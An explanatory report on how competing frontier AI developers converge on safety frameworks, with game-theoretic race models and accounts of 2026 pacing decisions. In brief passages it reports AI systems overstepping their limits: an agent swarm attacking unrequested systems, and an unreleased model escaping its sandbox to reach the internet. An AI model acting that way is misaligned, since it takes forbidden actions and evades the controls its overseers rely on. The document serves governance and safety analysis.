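# How Competing Frontier AI Developers Arrive at Shared Safety Practices

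## The developers, their safety practices and the ways practices spread

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Each decides largely for itself how to keep those models from causing serious harm, but since about 2023 their decisions have become similar. Most of them test new models for the same dangerous abilities, report the results in similar documents and promise similar protections. The companies read one another's policies, hired one another's staff, worked with the same outside testers and signed the same government accords, but no single authority imposed the shared practices. How the practices spread does not show whether they make AI safer, and older industries that went through something similar, such as nuclear power and finance, have a mixed record.

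### Who the developers are

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. At the end of 2026, three companies clearly qualify: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI research arm is Google DeepMind. One way to rank them is by the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests that the firm Artificial Analysis runs on every major model. Anthropic's newest model scores 65, the highest of 74 models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

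The ranking of developers changes from week to week. In late October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and Google's best entry scored 50. Souissi (2026) reported in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* that Google topped two major rankings in the first week of November. Anthropic then retook first place on the index, while *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put OpenAI first on a different benchmark, which has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and law.

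Beyond these three, it is less clear which companies belong in the group. The Chinese company Moonshot AI scored 46 in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it has since released for anyone to download. Two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32. The gap depends partly on the choice of tests. The best open model was 3 points behind the leader on the previous set, and 12 points behind when Artificial Analysis changed the tests. Kimi also scored highest on one of the nine tests, and Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored highest on another. A company can trail on average and still be the first to reach a particular dangerous skill, which matters more for safety than its average score.

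Another way to define the group is by who takes part in the industry's common safety arrangements. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most capable models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models and introduced the idea of such policies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. A slightly different six signed the voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House in September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) and *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) name the same six signatories.

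| Company | Published safety policy (December 2025) | Frontier Model Forum member (November 2025) | Joint Commitment signatory (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia, xAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | No | No | No |

Even this table depends on which accords it includes. Microsoft did not sign at the White House, but LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (December 2026) that it signed the Dumfries House Principles, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, and that a British non-profit drafted the ten principles. The two Chinese companies in the bottom row are a larger gap. Any minimum standard that these arrangements produce will cover only part of the field.

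There are so few leading firms that each can read everything its rivals publish about safety and try their models on the day of release. The small number also means that one defector can change what the rest do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that if one company adopts weaker rules, the others come under pressure to match it, and notes that the companies acknowledge this. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem". Google DeepMind has written that its policy would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". OpenAI judges its models partly by marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what other actors have already made possible, so a careless release by one firm makes the next firm's release look less dangerous.

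### What a safety practice is

One safety practice is testing models before release to find out whether they could help someone do grave harm. In biology, testers may run an uplift trial, in which they compare people without specialist training who attempt a task with the model's help against a group without that help. METR notes that Anthropic used such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, together with a standard set of laboratory questions. For hacking, researchers have built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, and they record how far an AI agent gets. The results depend on the testers' effort, because a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

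A developer may also publish a report on each new model, usually called a "system card" or "model card", describing what the company tested and found. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that its o1-preview model could help experts with the operational planning of known biological threats, and that a later product, deep research, was "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" before safeguards were added. Rivals and regulators can read these reports and notice what is missing.

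A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Someone who steals a copy can run the model on other machines and remove the developer's safeguards, so every other precaution depends on keeping the weights secure. Developers generally promise stronger security for more dangerous models, which they expect to attract better-equipped thieves.

Companies combine these practices in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The core is a set of if-then rules. OpenAI's framework, for instance, sets rules for two levels of capability. If a model reaches "High" capability in some area, the company will not release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not the company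 plans to release it. Developers began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and California law now requires large developers to publish and follow one.

METR compared the twelve published frameworks element by element. All twelve companies described safeguards on how people may use a model, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only seven, the fewest for any element, committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, which the reliability of the tests depends on.

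### On paper, in practice, and for the same reasons

Developers can agree in three distinct ways. They converge on paper when they publish policies with the same content, and they converge in practice when they follow the same practices. They agree on reasons when they follow those practices because they share a view of what the danger is and how the practices reduce it.

The written policies of three companies on two continents have converged on nearly the same threshold for biological weapons, based on nearly the same kind of user. Anthropic sets its threshold at a model that significantly helps people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make and use such weapons. OpenAI's policy refers to "novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background, and the policy of G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, refers to someone with only introductory biology experience.

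Eleven of twelve frameworks cover weight security, but this is weak evidence that companies follow through. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of how well AI companies had kept earlier voluntary promises. They did worst on weight security and best on measures such as watermarking, which marks content as machine-made. The study assessed those earlier promises rather than the frameworks. Companies also have good reason to keep quiet about their security, so they may be doing more than outsiders can see.

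Reasons come apart in the case of hacking. Anterola and colleagues compared the three leading companies' rules in July 2026. OpenAI's High level depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on consequences: whether the model gives attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The difference is easier to see in the formula that Anterola and colleagues use for the expected harm from one type of attack,

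E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. A model's skill bears most directly on P. The whole product also depends on how many attackers there are, how much damage each success does, and whether the developer gives the model to everyone or only to vetted customers. One and the same model can therefore cross OpenAI's line and leave Google DeepMind's uncrossed. Anthropic, for its part, has no threshold for hacking: an earlier version of its policy named the danger but put off deciding where the line should fall, and the version of February 2026 dropped the category with that question still open. It went on testing for the ability, with no commitment in its policy about what a bad result would trigger.

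Three companies run broadly similar tests but could respond to the same result in three different ways. An observer who counted only the tests would conclude that the companies' practices had converged. A company's reason for adopting a practice also affects how long the practice lasts. If it adopted a test because its rivals had one, it has little reason to keep the test once it becomes slow or expensive and a rival drops it.

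### Why organisations in one field grow alike

Sociologists have an established explanation for this kind of drift towards sameness. In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations such as hospitals, schools and firms resemble one another so much. They thought market competition no longer explained the similarity, and that the pressure now came from the state and the professions. Paradoxically, they argued, people who run organisations act rationally and try to change them, and in doing so make them more and more similar. They called this process isomorphism, from the Greek for "same shape", and identified three causes.

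Coercion is pressure from bodies that an organisation depends on. Governments exert it through accords and laws. Insurers can also exert it by setting conditions for cover, if a developer cannot do business without insurance.

Organisations imitate those that look successful when they are unsure what works, and AI developers face this kind of uncertainty about safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that the field lacks clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk, linking capabilities to such levels and choosing safeguards to match. A company that must write a policy anyway will find a rival's policy the handiest guide, so one would expect to see imitation most in the copying of published frameworks.

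The third cause, which DiMaggio and Powell call normative, is shared professional training. People who learned the same methods and move between employers in the same small field share an idea of proper work. Among AI developers, staff who change companies and outside evaluators who test several developers' models in turn spread this idea.

Developers exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum and test one another's models, and this channel fits the scheme badly. They may simply be imitating one another, but they may also be learning which methods work, which reduces the uncertainty that leads developers to imitate.

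A further limit of the account, and the serious one for safety, is that it explains why organisations become similar without claiming that the shared form is good. DiMaggio and Powell expect the process to continue whether or not anyone has evidence that it improves performance. "Best practice" here means a way of working that informed people in an industry think a careful firm would follow, whether or not it works. In each case, we also need to rule out the possibility that several competent teams facing the same threat reached the same answer independently. Any security engineer, for example, would think of protecting the weights. Arbitrary shared details, such as an odd phrase or a cut-off with no particular rationale, are better evidence of copying.

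### Two claims to measure

Whether convergence is good news comes down to two claims that one could, in principle, check against the record.

One possible change is a rise in the floor, the standard that the least careful developer in the group meets. Researchers can measure the floor by scoring every developer on a fixed list of practices and tracking the lowest score over time. The average is a poor measure of it because two excellent companies can raise the average while the worst stays the same. Researchers also need to track which developers are in the group, since a newcomer less careful than the rest lowers the floor even if no other developer changes its practices.

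The other claim is that developers' failures become more alike. A shared blind spot is a risk that several developers miss for the same reason. The relevant measure is how often a second developer misses a risk that the first has missed, compared with how often it would if their mistakes were unrelated.

Advocates of cooperation tend to expect gains on both counts. Felstead argues that exchanging safety methods raises the minimum level of safety across the industry, and that joint testing "avoids blind spots unique to individual labs". The second claim is right, but only for blind spots that the labs don't share, because a rival's testers can catch what one company overlooked only if they look in different places.

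Both claims can be true. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria that draw on risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would score 54%, three times the current median. Copying could therefore improve the weaker companies a great deal, at least on paper. But if all twelve did this, they would still share the same gaps, which account for the remaining 46% of the score.

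Convergence can lower or raise the risk of disaster, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose three developers each miss 20% of serious dangers, independently of one another. The chance that all three miss a given danger is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Now suppose they converge on a better method that misses only 10%, but always the same 10%. Each developer misses half as many dangers as before, but the chance that all three miss a given danger has risen from 0.8% to 10%. The chance that at least one of them misses it has fallen from about 49% to 10%. In this example, convergence greatly reduces the risk if a single developer's mistake is enough to cause a disaster, but increases it if a developer that spots a danger can warn the others and so prevent the harm everywhere.

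## Why competitors might agree on safety, and why agreements fail

Rival companies have a strong reason to care about one another's safety because an accident at one can hurt them all. An out-of-control AI system might damage computers everywhere, or an accident might lead to new regulation or lost public trust. This shared risk makes every developer want its rivals to be careful, but it gives each developer much less reason to be careful itself, because a firm that cuts corners keeps all the savings and bears only part of the risk.

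### One firm's accident, every firm's loss

In 2002 the management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett named the part of this hazard that works through public trust the "reputation commons". Barnett and King argue in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that people outside an industry can't easily judge each firm separately, so what they learn about one firm changes their view of the rest. As long as outsiders can't tell the firms apart, the industry's reputation is like a shared fishery, which any one boat can ruin for the others.

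Share prices suggest that one company's failure can hurt its rivals. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study in which a drug recall by one company lowered the shares of 50 rivals by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company making the recall. The shares of American electric utilities fell as a group after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Barnett and King acknowledge that none of this isolates the cause, and investors may have feared new rules more than lost trust. Governments do sometimes penalise a whole industry because they can't find the culprits, as the United States did when it charged all chemical producers for cleaning up toxic dumps.

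After a big disaster, firms' reputations seem to depend more on one another. "We were doing fine until Exxon spilled all that oil," an executive at its rival Amoco said after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill. In the American chemical industry, Barnett and King found that one firm's accidents hurt the others more after a major crisis, and less once the industry set up a body to regulate itself. But they also note that researchers studying several such bodies have found benefits to the industry and no sign that members behaved less harmfully. Firms that share a reputation may find it cheaper to win outsiders' trust than to become safer.

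Anthropic's chief executive has made a similar argument about AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to them, because similar but milder ones had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. His reasoning had little to do with reputation.

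### A game with two firms

A simple game with invented numbers shows why a shared hazard isn't enough to keep firms careful. Two firms each decide whether to keep an expensive safeguard. A firm that drops it gains 3 in saved money or time, but the added danger lowers both firms' results by 2. Each cell in the table gives the firm's own result first and its rival's second.

| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops it |
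|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps the safeguard** | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
| **Firm drops it** | +1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If the rival keeps its safeguard, a firm does better by dropping its own (+1 instead of 0). If the rival drops its safeguard, the firm still does better by dropping its own (−1 instead of −2). So both firms drop their safeguards, and both end up worse off than if neither had. This happens whenever the gain from dropping a safeguard is larger than the harm to the firm that drops it (here 2) but smaller than the total harm to everyone (here 4).

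Cutting is better by exactly 1 in either case, so any penalty greater than 1 removes the incentive to cut. The penalty could be a fine, a higher insurance premium, or the loss of customers who prefer a careful supplier.

Firms that meet repeatedly have another way out, because each can threaten to answer a breach. Suppose that both keep the safeguard until one discovers that the other has cut, and that from then on both cut for ever. Let *d* be the discount factor, the value today of a gain of 1 in the next period. If the breach stays hidden for *k* periods, the cutter collects +1 in each of them and −1 in every period afterwards:

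(1 + *d* + … + *d*^(k−1)) − (*d*^k + *d*^(k+1) + …) = (1 − 2*d*^k) / (1 − *d*).

Keeping the safeguard earns 0, so a firm does at least as well by keeping it only if this total is zero or less, which requires *d*^k ≥ 1/2. The discount factor must be at least 0.5 if the rival notices after one period, about 0.84 if it notices after four, and about 0.94 if it notices after twelve.

The discount factor also reflects the chance that the game ends. Suppose each period is one quarter, and a firm sees a 20% chance per quarter that somebody wins the race for good. Its discount factor is then at most 0.8, however patient it is. It will keep the agreement if rivals can detect a breach within three quarters (0.8³ is 0.51), but not if they need a full year (0.8⁴ is 0.41). Developers who expect the race to end soon are therefore less likely to keep an agreement when breaches take a long time to detect.

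Developers can therefore agree more easily on practices their rivals can see. Anyone can check on the day of a release whether a company has published a report on its new model. It is much harder to find out how much effort the testers made, or how well the company guards the model's weights. The record loosely fits this pattern. Thorough testing is the rarest promise in the published frameworks, and the earlier promises that companies kept worst were those on weight security. The game gives a reason to expect policies to converge faster than behaviour, and it shows that an outside tester with good access can shorten *k*.

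The threat of punishment is a weak point because a firm has to make its own products more dangerous to punish a rival. This harms the public and also the firm itself, since it shares the risk. After a breach both firms would rather forgive and start again, and a rival that foresees this may not take the threat seriously. Some published safety policies contain a mild form of this threat, in clauses that make a company's own safeguards depend on what rivals do.

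### Models of the race

Developers choose how fast to go as well as whether to keep a safeguard. In an early model of the choice of speed, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe, and how hostility between teams can add to the danger. In November 2026, Gan built a much more detailed model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* to study how much faster competing developers go than they would under a rule that bound all of them.

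The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research that makes models more capable. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Total computing power doubles every six months regardless of these choices. Arriving one year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize against that rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out every developer's stake.

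The danger at each moment is

λ = [*h*(F) + *k*(F) × speed] × e^(−S),

where F is the capability of the models, *h* the danger of having such models in use, *k* the danger of each step to stronger ones, and S the stock of safety knowledge. (This *k* has nothing to do with the detection lag above.) Knowledge builds up with time, and in Gan's calibration one year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Going slower therefore helps, because each level of capability arrives when people know more. It also hurts, because the world spends more months exposed at each level.

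Gan calls the danger that one more month of delay removes the value of a month, V. A common rule that maximises the developers' joint payoff slows everyone down until V falls to the monthly discount rate, *r*. A developer in a race stops slowing down much earlier, at

V = *r* + (N − 1)*r* + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The middle term arises because each developer counts only one Nth of the danger that its own speed adds. The last term is the pull of taking the prize from somebody else. With three developers the terms are 0.25%, 0.5% and 7.5% a month, or about 8.3% in all. A racing developer thus refuses any delay that doesn't remove 33 times as much danger as would satisfy the three of them acting together.

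| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

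Adding developers makes each of them race harder if the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on how many developers there are. Each counts a smaller fraction of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. If each newcomer instead adds its own danger, individual developers may slow down as the group grows, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

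The reward for speed causes most of the damage in these figures. OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, includes a promise that would reduce that reward. OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and would start helping it. The wording leaves open who decides when a project is close enough.

A more surprising remedy is open source, by which Gan means that every developer publishes every finding about capabilities immediately, so that all of them work from the same frontier and nobody can get ahead. Each developer then has to take full account of the danger its research adds to. In the model, developers slow down to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them. Offering a finished model for download, as Moonshot AI does, falls far short of this ideal. Real releases come late, leave much research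 private, and reach foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out.

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and chose κ to match. The model therefore shows how strong the pull of the prize must be if developers race this fast, but it can't show that they do.

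When Gan lowered the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the gap between racing and a common rule shrank from 69 percentage points to 21, and the prize explained 44% of the gap on average, down from 65%. If that chance is below about 11.8%, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimate of catastrophe is 5 to 10%, which is below that threshold, but those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff and so should be lower than ones that do. The case for delay also assumes that safety research progresses with time. If it didn't, slowing down would only prolong the exposure, and even the common rule would not require it.

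In one of Gan's checks, raising every developer's safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, but the developers also sped up and put 75% into capability research. A safety agreement that doesn't limit speed loses part of its benefit when developers speed up in this way. The Joint Commitment covers controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

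### Holding back alone in 2026

Companies began to slow down voluntarily in 2026, which gives these theories a rough test. This is called "pacing the frontier", which the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses to mean moderating when developers build AI above a given level of capability.

Amodei (2026) thinks one careful company can get the others to follow without any agreement, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he calls this a "Race to the Top". When new recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the two-firm game, this is a reward for keeping the safeguard, and a reward larger than 1 would be enough. It works only if recruits can tell the firms apart, which the public can't do in the reputation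 commons, and only for practices that recruits can see.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also races to build the most capable AI, which pushes rivals to race too. He adds that candidates may name a practice just to show they fit in, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters. Amodei concedes part of the first point, acknowledging that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

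OpenAI held back a training run before Anthropic did. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) dates OpenAI's delay to September and describes a model that got around security safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI also ruled out a stock market listing in 2026 over safety concerns, which *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) suggested might leave Anthropic more room for its own. Anthropic did not rule out a 2026 listing, and by late November investors were trading its shares.

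Anthropic made its own one-sided promise in September, when Amodei's first essay committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside testers with continuing access like an employee's. Amodei also called on governments to require the same of Anthropic's rivals. He wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, but warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Later that month, the Joint Commitment called for each signatory to have an independent external auditor or evaluator, which Amodei counts as a similar step. This is the closest example in 2026 of developers matching a rival's move, but it came through the White House, and an external auditor is a looser requirement than a tester with an employee's access.

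Agreement on speed proved harder. According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman described to his staff three proposals the industry had discussed, but getting every frontier developer to agree looked difficult.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic wanted tighter security for the model's weights and better alignment, so that the model would more reliably do what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed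 limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees also moved to safety work. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable.

Anthropic's 14-day pretraining delay probably slows AI progress very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If Anthropic kept up the delay throughout takeoff, it would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a delay of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies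 how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

A sacrifice this small is a weak test of whether a developer would accept a serious loss for safety. Investors didn't seem to see a loss at all. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

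No rival had matched the delay in the first days after the announcement. Lotz reports no new pause at OpenAI and none at Google, Meta or xAI, although Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on the day of the announcement that proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three leading developers, each held back a training run within about four months. But OpenAI acted after a failure of its own, and Amodei presented Anthropic's delay as a higher standard the company had set for itself, so neither delay appears to be part of a bargain.

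Gan's model would also predict this lack of response. When one of three racing developers slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is large enough and speed up if it is smaller, and at Gan's baseline the two effects cancel out. Even if one developer almost stopped its capability research, the other two would cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if the same restraint bound all three.

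## Copying published safety policies

Developers have copied one another's safety policies far more readily than they have matched one another's release delays. The companies that followed Anthropic in writing frontier safety frameworks borrowed structure and wording, and at least one also seems to have borrowed exceptions.

### Twelve policies from one proposal

The idea began outside the companies, when METR proposed it in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he worked with METR to develop and pitch the idea. He wanted a "forcing function", meaning that if a company states in its own policy that training a stronger model without certain protections is unsafe, it has a reason to build those protections quickly.

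Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first such framework, took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Looking back in February, Anthropic (2026) counted this as a success because both rivals had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", though Google DeepMind took eight. It's also hard to say how much credit Anthropic deserves, because METR was promoting the same idea in 2023, and a company that listened to METR could have written something similar without copying Anthropic.

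Later in May 2024, sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and developers, to publish policies of this kind. Four more joined afterwards. All nine companies that followed the first three published after Seoul, so they may have been imitating the leaders, keeping a public promise, or both. METR counted twelve policies in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had published none. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, reports that the total was still twelve in March 2026.

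### From one company's text to shared wording

In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 2.0 and introduced Capability Reports, which gather the evidence on what a model can do, and Safeguards Reports, which gather the evidence on whether the protections are good enough. In its notes on that version, Anthropic (2026) described the policy as an example from which others "might draw inspiration".

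METR does most of the comparing. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* first appeared in August 2024, when there were three policies, and was updated in November 2024, March 2025 and December 2025. It breaks the policies into elements and quotes the companies' wording under each, so a company drafting its own policy can see what rivals have included and which omissions outsiders will notice. METR's *Published company policies* also offers example drafts and help to any lab considering a policy. Although METR calls the drafts illustrative and says that listing a policy doesn't endorse it, the same small organisation proposed this type of policy, wrote samples and keeps the best-known comparison.

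The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the clearest borrowing between developers, because OpenAI acknowledged it in footnotes. The company says that its Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's recent framework helped shape the five criteria OpenAI uses to decide which dangers to track. OpenAI published this version in April 2025, six months after Anthropic's.

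The two companies also made nearly the same change to how they treat self-replication and AI research. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself to other machines and keep itself running. Version 2.0 reduced that threshold to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, and added a new threshold for automating AI research. OpenAI then moved self-replication to a list of topics for further study and gave AI self-improvement its own category. Anthropic downgraded self-replication because it had decided that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, didn't call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI did so because it thought nobody had yet worked out in enough detail how self-replication would lead to severe harm. OpenAI doesn't credit Anthropic for the change, and two competent teams might have made it independently.

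Wording has converged most on biological weapons, where Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 all describe a user with a little technical training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that Microsoft's High level covers help for a "medium-skilled actor", such as someone with a STEM education (science, technology, engineering or mathematics). Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate STEM degree. Magic, which builds coding models, refers to a "non-expert malicious actor".

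### What spread and what didn't

METR's December 2025 edition lists which of nine elements each policy contains, so sorting its results by company shows how many of them each one adopted.

| Company | Elements present | Elements missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, G42 | 9 | None |
| Amazon | 8 | Conditions for halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Conditions for halting release; drawing out full abilities in tests |
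| xAI | 6 | Conditions for halting development; drawing out full abilities; testing schedule |
| Naver | 5 | Capability thresholds; weight security; conditions for halting development; drawing out full abilities |
| Nvidia | 5 | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting release; drawing out full abilities; testing schedule |
| Cohere | 4 | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting release and development; drawing out full abilities; testing schedule |

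Safety policies lost some of their common elements as more companies adopted them. Every policy METR studied in August 2024 had capability thresholds, the "if" in the if-then rules, but by the end of 2025 a quarter of the policies had none. The elements that all twelve companies kept include a plan for updating the policy, which takes almost no effort to write. The elements missing from some policies mostly require a company to stop something or to test more thoroughly.

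Having every element doesn't show that a company has accepted a burdensome constraint, though. G42's policy has all nine, as OpenAI's does, but G42 isn't a frontier developer, so it gives up little by promising to halt at a capability level its models may not reach for years. METR also records only whether each element is present, not how strong it is. It warns that the policies differ substantially: Cohere's covers insecure code and discriminatory outputs, while xAI's and Magic's rely on benchmark scores much more than the others do.

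Developers still disagree about when AI has automated too much of their own research. OpenAI's Critical level is met by either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or an improvement as large as the step from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time such a step took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, July version) sets its threshold at the point where either models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled and automation is a plausible cause.

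If automation tripled the pace of progress, it would meet Anthropic's speed threshold but probably not OpenAI's, although the two companies measure speed somewhat differently. OpenAI's threshold is higher and carries a harsher consequence, since the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. Anthropic promises ambitious security research, close monitoring of its internal AI development and a report that an outside expert reviews.

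Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since February 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In April it explained that "doubling" referred to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools merely kept progress steady while other sources of progress slowed.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

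A model's marginal risk shrinks whenever a rival releases something dangerous. The three leading developers partly guard against this by measuring some dangers against fixed baselines. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, and for new kinds of weapon Anthropic suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. A rival's release can't change those baselines, but it can still affect the next decision, about how strong a company's safeguards need to be.

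Anthropic had such an exception from the start, but it was so narrow that it would hardly ever apply. Williams and Freund trace how it expanded.

| Policy | What a rival has to do | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (September 2023) | Scale up so recklessly that it threatens imminent global catastrophe | Loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 (October 2024) | Pass one of Anthropic's thresholds, or be about to, without equivalent protections | Lower its own protections, while urging the US government to act |
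| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards, under three conditions |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Nothing | Start from weaker protections, and strengthen them if rivals do or if Anthropic is clearly ahead |

OpenAI's conditions require it to "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, announce the change, ensure that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". It argues that an unprotected release elsewhere would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. This argument is good for misuse, since a terrorist whom one company refuses can go to another. It is much weaker for a model that escapes its developer's control, because a second escaped model does additional harm.

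The exception could bring careful developers down towards the minimum standard without lowering that minimum. Suppose three developers' protections rate 8, 7 and 3 out of 10. Under OpenAI's wording, the first two could drop to just above 3 if they showed that this added no meaningful risk, and the average would fall from 6 to a little over 3. The lowest score would stay at 3, because the third developer is already below the others and so can't use the exception.

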